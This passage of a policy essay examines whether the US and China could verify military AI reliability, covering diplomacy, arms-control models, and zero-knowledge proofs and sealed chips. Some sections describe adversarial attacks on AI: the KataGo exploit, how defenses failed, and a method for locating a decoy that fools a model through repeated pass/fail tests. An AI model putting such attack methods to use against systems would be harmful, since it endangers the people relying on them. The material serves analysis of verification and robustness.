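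The experts also want states to publish parts of their T&E processes, and to consider releasing:

- documentation standards, policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled military systems
- the criteria for deciding how rigorously to test safety-critical components and how to reduce their risks
- the criteria for judging how severe a potential accident would be
- standards and procedures for legal reviews
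- the processes for including AI risk in the assessment of a system's overall risks

The list contains no test results, failure rates or models. A separate practice covers communicating results to military commanders and civilian leaders, but it does not mention foreign governments.

Some of these documents could still make later claims easier to judge. If a navy published its criteria before an exercise like the American one with four prototype vessels, it couldn't decide afterwards which interventions to count as failures. A foreign government would still have to trust the navy's log, but it would have one less reason to be suspicious.

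The experts protect secrets mainly by letting each state decide what to disclose. They say states should release documents "where possible given national security considerations", and that standards for handling serious accidents should take account of the need to protect classified information. But those standards could also settle whether an investigation takes place "within or beyond national jurisdiction", which leaves room for more intrusive scrutiny. Outside investigators could give a rival evidence that the system's owner had not selected, which is probably why few militaries would admit them.

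Horowitz and Scharre consider Track 2 talks low-risk because the talks don't commit any government to anything, and think the benefits are limited for the same reason. Some participants may later enter government and take the ideas with them. A separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has worked on more basic matters, including a shared glossary of AI terms and whether to put some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. A glossary doesn't show that any system works, but incident reports between two governments aren't very useful if each defines "incident" differently.

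### What governments have promised

Governments have been more cautious. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. States that endorse it accept that they should test military AI rigorously, for well-defined uses and throughout its life, and should release appropriate information about how they are implementing it. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides what information is appropriate.

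The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of their two most important participants, the United States and China. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next document, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the document from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, which only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

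The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and a broader one on military AI a year later. Both instructed the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Governments can choose to describe their testing in these submissions, but the process gives them no way to check what others write.

After their governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested such an agreement in 2021. They noted that a state would lose relatively little if its partner cheated, since most states would sign only if they already intended to keep humans in charge. That makes the promise easy to make, but it also means a rival learns little from it. Biden and Xi also left open how reliable an AI warning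 system has to be before it advises the human who decides.

### The incident channel of 2026

American and Chinese officials returned to the subject in September 2026. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that economic officials meeting in New York had discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Later that week, President Donald Trump hosted Xi in Washington, and both governments then announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which scheduled the next exchange for November or earlier. CNN had published the cargo ship story two days before the New York talks, but Huxiu notes that neither government has linked the story to the talks.

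China's foreign ministry said China and the United States would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details.

Whether the AI channel will provide evidence about reliability depends on what the two states are required to report. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel must not remain a verbal agreement. It called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and on what happens to a side that fails to report. Without reports, it added, nobody can build a record of cases or work out how the risks are changing. If both sides reported every serious failure, each would slowly learn how often the other's systems go wrong. If they can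 choose what to report, they will probably report the failures that the other side has already seen.

Neither government has settled these matters in public. On 17 November, a week before the end of the period set for the dialogue, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Huxiu identifies a further disagreement over who decides that an incident threatens national security and whether one side can set the reporting threshold alone.

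A hotline can also go unanswered. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Horowitz and Scharre observe that military dialogues are hardest when trust is low, which is when states need them most. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that states should get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Gilad Abiri writes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the American and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

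Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the talks to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come in public to discussing the openness about T&E that Horowitz and Scharre proposed. But Bessent was apparently talking about general AI models, and a model that passes its tests before release may behave differently once a military has retrained it and connected it to sensors and weapons.

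It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days later, Abiri's article still described the dialogue as due in November.

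The two leaders also disagree about wider AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (September 2026).

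Bessent did announce one result from Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

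Even if both sides keep this promise, it won't make their AI reliable. People were involved throughout the cargo ship episode. Analysts consulted the chatbot, their superiors believed its report, and crews took off to act on it before someone else checked. To judge the risk of a repeat, China would need to know how often American tools produce such false reports and how often someone catches them. The two governments have announced nothing that obliges the United States to share that information.

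## The case that rivals cannot afford to be open

The United States has a good reason not to tell China how often American intelligence tools produce false reports. If Chinese officers learned what kinds of material cause these errors, they could try to supply such material. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves a claim may also help the other side fight you.

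Supporters of openness know about the trade-off, and CNAS (2022) cites it as a reason states are reluctant to accept monitoring. Critics go further and argue that often no amount of openness would both convince a rival and be safe for the state that offers it. Chinese strategists seem to share the worry. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro evaluated over 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found the view that transparency gives the opponent operational advantages.

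### Enough transparency to catch cheating

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states refuse arms inspectors. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree on limits and both save money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why they don't, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could always dispel that fear by letting in enough inspectors.

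In the model, one state might arm itself and a rival watches it. In each round, the two states divide something worth 1. The rival either offers a division or takes a costly action, such as a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to arm in secret. Under a deal, the first state stays unarmed and the rival makes more generous offers, which stop if the rival catches it cheating.

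Without inspection, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

The symbols mean:

- δ: how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with one now
- λ: the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds
- τ: the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded
- *S*: what the two states together gain from having a deal
- *k*: the cost of one round of arming
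- *W*: what the state could expect from a conflict once it had armed
- *V*: what it gets if the deal collapses before then

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most a cheating state can lose, multiplied by the chance that its rival learns of the cheating. The rival learns of it if the arming succeeds, because a newly armed state will show its strength to get better terms, or if the arming fails and the rival detects the attempt.

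With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *W* − *V* = 5 and *S* = 2, the temptation to cheat is 0.375. If the rival's spies and satellites would detect only 5% of failed attempts, the expected loss is 0.28, so the state will cheat and no deal is possible. If they would detect 30%, the expected loss is 0.70 and the deal can hold. The break-even detection rate is about 11%.

### Enough security to admit inspectors

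Inspectors could raise detection from 5% to 30%. If they learned only whether the state was complying, this would always work. Coe and Vaynman prove that without a trade-off some deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat, and that it never needs perfect monitoring. But inspectors usually learn other things too, and their government may be able to use these in a war. A deal with inspection must therefore also satisfy

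1 + δ*I* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *I* is what a conflict is worth to the inspecting state while it has inspectors in place, and *V* is what the inspected state gets if it shuts them out and the deal collapses before it has armed. The right-hand side is the value of everything the two states will ever divide, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left-hand side adds the value of the current round to what each state could get by abandoning the deal. The inspecting state could use what it has learned to attack in the next round, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and start arming. If the left-hand side exceeds 20, no division can keep both states in the deal.

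Suppose, consistent with the earlier example, that without inspection a conflict is worth 15 to the watching state and 3 to the other, or 8 once the other has armed. Suppose also that inspectors who raise the chance of detection to 30% learn enough to shift these values to 17 for the watching state and 1 for the other. The table compares this with narrower inspections that reveal half as much for the same chance of detection.

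| Monitoring | Value of conflict to the two states | Expected loss from cheating against temptation | Value of abandoning the deal against total value | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors, 5% detection | 15 and 3 | 0.28 against 0.375 | Does not apply | No |
| Broad inspections, 30% detection | 17 and 1 | 0.70 against 0.565 | 20.4 against 20 | No |
| Narrow inspections, 30% detection | 16 and 2 | 0.70 against 0.47 | 19.4 against 20 | Yes |

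The broad inspections would deter cheating, but they would make an attack so attractive to the inspecting state that the other state couldn't safely allow them. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm.

Coe and Vaynman model arming, so applying their model to badly tested AI is only an illustration. Suppose the United States and China agree to field drone boats only after the boats pass certain tests. Either side could cheat by secretly fielding boats that hadn't passed. Satellites would rarely catch this, so each side would want to see the other's test records or send observers to its test range.

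The model doesn't fit this case perfectly, and the differences mostly make a deal look harder. The model has no false alarms, but a well-tested boat will sometimes fail, and a rival could take the failure as proof that the boat's owner skipped the tests. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. Successful arming also becomes public at once in the model, whereas a navy could keep quiet about how little it had tested, so its rival would need to be better at detection.

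But untested boats may not be much use. With the numbers above, neither navy is tempted to cheat if *W* − *V* is below about 1.05, so they need no monitoring. Horowitz and Scharre argue that militaries want weapons that work, which amounts to saying that this gap is usually small.

### Inspections that states refused

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. In one, after the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American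 officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily count battleships under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers worried that France, as well as Britain's enemies, would find out, because the French might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend them.

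These two cases suggest that a refusal to share AI test results would be hard to interpret. Iraq refused inspections although it had no banned weapons, and Britain refused them partly because its forces were weak. A state that won't show how its targeting software performs may have bad software, or good software with a weakness it needs to hide.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off, as they did during the Cold War. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections in their own factories either. In the next round, the United States proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet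 leaders decided that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The evidence that governments worried about inspectors is strong, especially for Britain, where Cabinet papers record the worry. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off is much harder to support, since the United States might have invaded for other reasons.

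### Technologies in the "dead zone"

Inspections are riskier for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 kinds of arms technology, nearly all of which also have civilian uses, by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If observers can't tell the versions apart, they need more intrusive inspections. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who look at one use of it will learn about many others.

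| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Best prospects for a deal (long-range missiles in the 1970s) | Deals with few or no inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Deals possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe found that negotiations in the dead zone either failed or produced deals that nobody could verify. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so a ban would have required close inspection, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much about other American uses of space. Nuclear technology is also hard to classify as civilian or military,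 since the same plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. But governments tend to keep nuclear technology separate from everything else, so inspections reveal less about their other activities.

Researchers have not settled why the American and Soviet missile deals of the 1970s became possible. Coe and Vaynman think the reason was better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in the missiles, which by then sat in underground silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets.

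Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because it will have uses everywhere and any signs of its military purpose will be deep in the code. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that persuading every leading military power to open up its AI currently seems "an insurmountable hurdle", but adds that this makes the risks more urgent.

But most of this research is about limiting weapons, which is harder than showing that a weapon works. To prove that its drone boat is reliable, a navy doesn't have to prove that a ferry company's navigation software has no military purpose. The difficulty of recognising military AI is therefore less of an obstacle here, but the breadth of its use is still a problem. If the same image-recognition model guides a navy's drone boats and missiles and also sorts its satellite photographs, a rival will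 learn something about all three from the boat's test results.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to agree on how AI systems behave than on which systems they may own. This supports the kind of incidents agreement Horowitz and Scharre proposed. But under such an agreement, a state finds out about a violation only after the damage is done.

Secrecy can also delay negotiations until a deal would do less good. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised 2026) argues that states keep new technologies secret to stop rivals from copying them, but that secrecy also makes it harder to tell how far the rivals have got. By the time the leader discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Canfil's examples include weapons that alter the weather and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. "The Opacity Trap" (Canfil 2026),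 an article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies, appears to develop the same argument.

A country that believes it leads in military AI might therefore see no reason to discuss testing with a rival, and discover too late that the rival has fielded a comparable system with worse safeguards. If Canfil is right, openness is still risky, but the leader should weigh the risks of secrecy too.

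### What an AI test report gives away

A state could try to avoid the trade-off by publishing only a failure rate. If it reported that its boats misidentify 2% of vessels, an enemy would learn little about how to fool the boats. But a worried neighbour would learn little either, because the boats could have been tested on a calm afternoon with three large ships in view. The neighbour would need details of the test to interpret the figure, and an enemy could use the same details.

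| Detail in the report | Why a foreign government would want it | How it could help an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The failure rate may be very different in fog or under jamming | It suggests conditions in which nobody has tested the system |
| Sensor limits | They help to show whether a failure came from the sensor or the software | They indicate what the system cannot detect |
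| Failure categories | Some failures are harmless and others could start a war | They point to mistakes that an enemy could try to provoke |
| Training data | A test means less if the system has already seen the answers | They reveal what the system has rarely met, and perhaps where the owner gets its intelligence |

The last entry could be especially sensitive. If the training data included close photographs of a new Chinese destroyer, China would want to know who took them.

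A software weakness can also matter more than a human one because every copy of a model may share it. If ten crews each have an independent 5% chance of falling for a decoy, the chance that all ten fall for it is about one in ten trillion. If ten boats run the same software and see roughly the same thing, the chance that all ten fall for it could be close to 5%, and it may be much higher if the enemy has tested the decoy on a captured boat. The boats would see the decoy from different angles, so their errors would not match perfectly. One update could also repair the whole fleet once the owner knew about the weakness.

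### The Go programs that lost to a trick

Research from a few years ago on the board game Go shows how serious a shared weakness can be and how hard it can be to remove. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering the game towards an unusual type of position that KataGo misjudged, and did not play Go especially well.

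The trick was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The attacking program also beat two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, though much less often.

These results support the critics of openness. Finding the weakness took many games against KataGo, which anyone can download. A foreign military would not normally have a copy of a classified targeting model to practise on, so secrecy would make finding such a weakness much harder. But once someone had found KataGo's weakness, a human needed only a short description to exploit it. A state that disclosed even one line under "failure categories" could therefore, in principle, save an enemy the whole search.

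Later defences helped only partly. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three of them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs, mostly with variations on the original trick.

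AI has improved a lot since then, and a current military system might resist such attacks better. War also gives an attacker fewer chances to practise than Go does. Still, Go has fixed rules and perfect information, which should make a Go program easier to defend than a drone boat. A navy should therefore not assume that retraining has removed a weakness just because the old attack no longer works.

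### What a state might reveal cheaply

Supporters of openness can reply that the procedures they want states to publish reveal very little that an enemy could exploit. Much of this information may already be public. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that military AI's standards and testing practices are partly public because of its commercial origins, which makes them easier to refer to in an agreement than classified programmes.

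In Coe and Vaynman's terms, publishing procedures would barely change what a conflict is worth to either side, but it would improve detection only slightly. Sometimes a slight improvement is enough. In the worked example, detection had to rise only from 5% to about 11%, and publishing a procedure might help, because foreign intelligence services would then know which trials to look for. If the gain from cheating (*W* − *V*) were twice as large, at 10, and everything else stayed the same, detection would have to reach about 39%, which published procedures alone would be very unlikely to achieve.

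Old test results are more informative than procedures, but publishing them could expose a navy's current weaknesses even after it has retired the model. In the Go research, retrained programs kept versions of the same weakness. The navy should first check whether its current model still makes the mistakes described in the old report, and whether the old sensors are still in use. If it finds no overlap, it could publish the results to show a rival how honestly it counts failures while revealing little about its present fleet. The rival would have reason to trust the navy's methods somewhat more, but would still have no direct evidence about the boats at sea.

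States can also limit what inspectors see by keeping other sensitive equipment away from what is being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which discusses controls on superintelligent AI, suggests that states keep the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI. A navy could test its boats at a range with no other secret equipment, which would protect the navy's other secrets but not those of the boats themselves.

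In a later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that a monitoring tool eases the trade-off only if the inspected state can confirm that the tool collects nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. If Chinese observers brought a recording device to an American test range, the Americans would want to take it apart, and China might not want to show them how it worked. Cryptography and secure hardware may help get around this problem, much as the sensor at the missile factory did.

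Rivals do sometimes accept intrusive monitoring, partly for political reasons. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leaders or domestic unrest can make arms control possible. States that expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. States that had relied on informal understandings may write them down with only light monitoring. If the same holds for military AI, officials would benefit from working out in advance which test records they could safely show, because the chance to trade them may be brief.

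## The case that cryptography and secure hardware can prove reliability without revealing the system

The sensor at the Soviet missile factory was meant to show American inspectors only whether a missile was a banned type. Cryptographers have developed much more general methods for the same purpose. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip, runs a program privately and can certify which program it ran. Supporters of the fourth position think states could use these tools to prove a test score to a rival while keeping the tested system secret.

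### Hiding a warhead's design from its inspector

The best-known arms control proposal of this kind is for verifying nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to know that a warhead is real, but a measurement detailed enough to confirm this would also reveal the design. Older schemes use an electronic "information barrier" that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only a green or red light, so the inspector has to trust the barrier. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in *Nature* that never records the sensitive measurement.

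The host sends neutrons through the warhead into a grid of detectors that each count the neutrons they receive. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce counts of 300, 800 and 500 in three of the detectors. Before the inspector arrives, the host secretly preloads those detectors with 700, 200 and 500 counts.

| Detector | Preloaded count | Real warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
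| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,150 |

Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 150 stands out. A real warhead gives roughly 1,000 everywhere, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

A dishonest host could preload a detector to match the fake instead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last minute which preloaded detector goes with which object. If one object is genuine and the other is a fake with its own matching detector, a random choice pairs them wrongly half the time. A cheating host would get through five rounds only once in 32 attempts, in line with the 95% confidence Glaser (2015) gave for the fifth round. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated an earlier version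 and could pick out an object missing 800 grams of plutonium. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later compared objects this way in an experiment, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, found that the method can leak secrets when something goes wrong. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show 700, 200 and 500, and the inspector could work out the secret counts by subtraction. A slight misalignment would reveal the edges of the warhead's parts. The reviewers saw no way to do without a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. Without one, a perfect series of results shows only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers.

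AI models are much easier to compare than warheads, because software can be checked bit for bit, but there is no agreed reference object to compare them with. A warhead that inspectors take from a deployed missile is probably real, because a state has little reason to put dummies on its missiles. A model taken from a deployed drone boat is probably the one the navy uses, but that doesn't make it reliable. A protocol for AI therefore needs a reliability test in place of the reference warhead.

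### Fixing the model and drawing the test

Suppose the US Navy wants to show China that the software on its drone boats rarely mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. A protocol could have four steps.

| Step | What it proves | What may leak | What China must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the model and test plan | The navy did not swap either one later | When the navy has a new model | The hash function |
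| Draw test items from both sides | The navy did not choose only easy items | What each side thinks worth testing | The labels on the items |
| Score the model in a sealed chip or with a zero-knowledge proof | The committed model earned the score | The score, and with a chip perhaps much more | The chip and its maker, or the proof software |
| Check the boats | The boats checked carry the tested model | Fleet size and how often the software changes | The chips on the boats, and the absence of a second computer |

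To commit to its model, the navy runs the model file and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The navy then publishes the code. Finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible, so the navy can't substitute another model later. The random number stops Chinese engineers from checking guesses about the model, such as whether it is a particular open-weight one. The navy commits to the test plan in the same way, fixing the conditions, the number of items, the pass mark and what counts as a failure.

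A navy could still commit to 100 models, test them all and announce only the best result. China should therefore insist on seeing the result for every model the navy commits to, or allow only one commitment per test. It should also hand over its test items only after the navy has committed to a model, since otherwise the navy could train the model on them.

Choosing the test items fairly is hard. If the navy supplies all of them, it may choose easy ones, such as images of large ships on calm afternoons. If China supplies them all, it can use the test to look for weaknesses. Suppose Chinese engineers have 1,000 possible decoys and suspect that exactly one fools the model badly enough to make it fail the test. They put 500 in the first test, and the result shows which half contains that decoy. Each further test halves the number left, so ten tests would find it, even if the navy released nothing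 but "pass" or "fail".

The navy could limit the number of tests and the share of items that come from China. Both sides could put items into a pool and draw at random. To make the draw fair, each side first commits to a secret number, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to choose the items.

China also has secrets to protect. Unpublished infrared images of its destroyers would make a demanding test but also excellent training data for the American navy.

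### Running the test inside a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment can hide the model from China and the test images from the United States. The manufacturer installs a signing key in the chip. The chip loads the model, the images and the scoring program in encrypted form, computes a hash of each, runs the test and signs a certificate listing the hashes and the score. China checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the one the navy published.

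*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol along these lines for civilian AI. A developer that won't share its model and an auditor that won't share its test data load their files into secure hardware, which runs the benchmark. They then publish a certified result in a public registry, so users can check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

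Protecting a navy from a hostile government is harder than protecting a company from its customers. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips of this kind, sometimes by attaching equipment to the memory, and a state that physically holds the machine has plenty of time to try. If an American company made the chip, China would also worry that Washington had obtained the signing key and could use it to certify any score. If the chip were Chinese, the Americans would instead worry about loading a classified model into a machine that China designed.

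Warhead inspectors face the same difficulty. Glaser and colleagues distinguish certification, in which the host confirms that a device reveals no secrets, from authentication, in which the inspector confirms that it works as designed. The two governments might achieve both if China supplied the chip and the Americans kept it. They could run the test in a shielded room whose only output is a pass-or-fail light, with guards from both sides, and then destroy the chip together. China would not expect its own chip to falsify the result in the navy's favour, and a chip with hidden spying functions would have almost no way to send data back to China. This would be slow and awkward to arrange, but armies already have experience guarding secret facilities.

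### Proving the score without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. Marleau and colleagues illustrate the idea with square roots. Suppose Alice wants to show Bob that she knows a square root of 15 modulo 77, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. She knows that 13 is one, because 13² is 169, which leaves 15. To hide the 13, she picks a random number, say 5, and sends Bob two numbers:

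- 5² = 25
- 15 × 25 = 375, which leaves 67

Bob asks for a root of one of them. If he chooses 25, Alice answers 5. If he chooses 67, she answers 5 × 13, or 65. With both answers Bob could calculate 13, but he gets only one, and Alice uses a new random number in every round. An impostor can prepare for either question but not for both, so each round exposes her half the time. Fewer than one impostor in a million would pass 20 rounds. Anyone can find roots modulo 77 by trial and error, so real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long.

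A neural network's calculations are also arithmetic, only far more of it, so a state can prove statements about them too. Let *W* be the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, *r* the random number in the commitment, *C* the published code and *f*(*W*, *x*) the model's answer to test item *x*. The navy proves that it knows *W* and *r* such that

*H*(*W*, *r*) = *C*, and *f*(*W*, *xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* for at least *k* of the *n* test items

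Here *H* is the hash function and each *yᵢ* is a correct answer. If *k* is 990 and *n* is 1,000, China learns that the committed model got at least 99% right. It doesn't learn which items the model got wrong, though it usually learns something about the model's size and structure.

The navy must run the model on China's secret test images to build the proof, so it has to see them. China then couldn't use those images as a secret test again, whereas a sealed chip could have kept them hidden. But many modern proofs don't require the two sides to exchange messages, and anyone can check them later, so an American ally could check the same proof as China.

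### How large a model anyone can prove

Until recently these proofs were much too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights.

In November, Anthropic released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and compared it with FlashProve.

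| System | Model size | Speed or cost | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which about 16 billion are active for each token | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip | Yes |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of output (a piece of text, usually a word or part of one), which would suit a test that asks "warship or fishing boat?" If each test item filled FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, 1,000 items would take about 2.6 hours on a single chip. Many models for drone boats are probably much smaller, so the amount of computing is no longer a good reason to dismiss this kind of test. However, FlashProve was built for language models, and someone would have to adapt it to a boat's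 cameras and radar.

Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models, and it would suit a classified model badly. He estimates that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, which is 20 tests of 1,000 items if each item needs its own proof.

Longer tests are a bigger problem than larger models. A boat that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. At FlashProve's speed, proving an hour of simulated sailing would take about 92 hours. The navy would also have to prove that it ran the simulator honestly. In a trial at sea, the proof could not show that the camera was pointing at a real ship, so observers would have to watch or both sides would have to trust the sensors.

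These systems also prove results about a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals, and its results can change with the chip or the order of the additions. A proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic, so the model has to be converted. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a navy proved the whole-number version's score but fielded the original, the proof would not cover the model in use.

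The software that checks the proofs also needs checking. FlashProve's developers have proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that its protocol is sound and reveals nothing it shouldn't. They have tested the programs that carry out the protocol but have not proved them correct.

### From the test range to the boat

If the model passes, China then needs some assurance that the boats off Luzon carry it. Each boat could have a secure chip. When an inspector sends the chip a random number, it signs that number together with the hash of the model the boat is running. The random number prevents the navy from replaying an old answer.

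The inspector should choose the boats after the navy has prepared them, as in the warhead protocol. If 10 boats in a fleet of 100 carry untested software, checking 5 at random has about a 42% chance of catching at least one of them. Checking 20 raises this to about 90%. But if the navy could change a boat's software by radio, it could load the approved model before the inspection and a different one afterwards.

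The boats could answer such challenges at sea, but answering would help reveal a boat's position. If every boat reported the same hash, China would also learn that they all run the same model, so a trick that works on one captured boat should work on the rest. The navy could instead use a different random number in each boat's commitment and prove in zero knowledge that the committed model is on an approved list.

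None of this would stop a navy from switching to an untested model when a war begins. Patell and Guest (2026) describe a related "type shift problem" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could show that it won't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A signal may be honest when a government sends it but become misleading once the leaders or their aims change.

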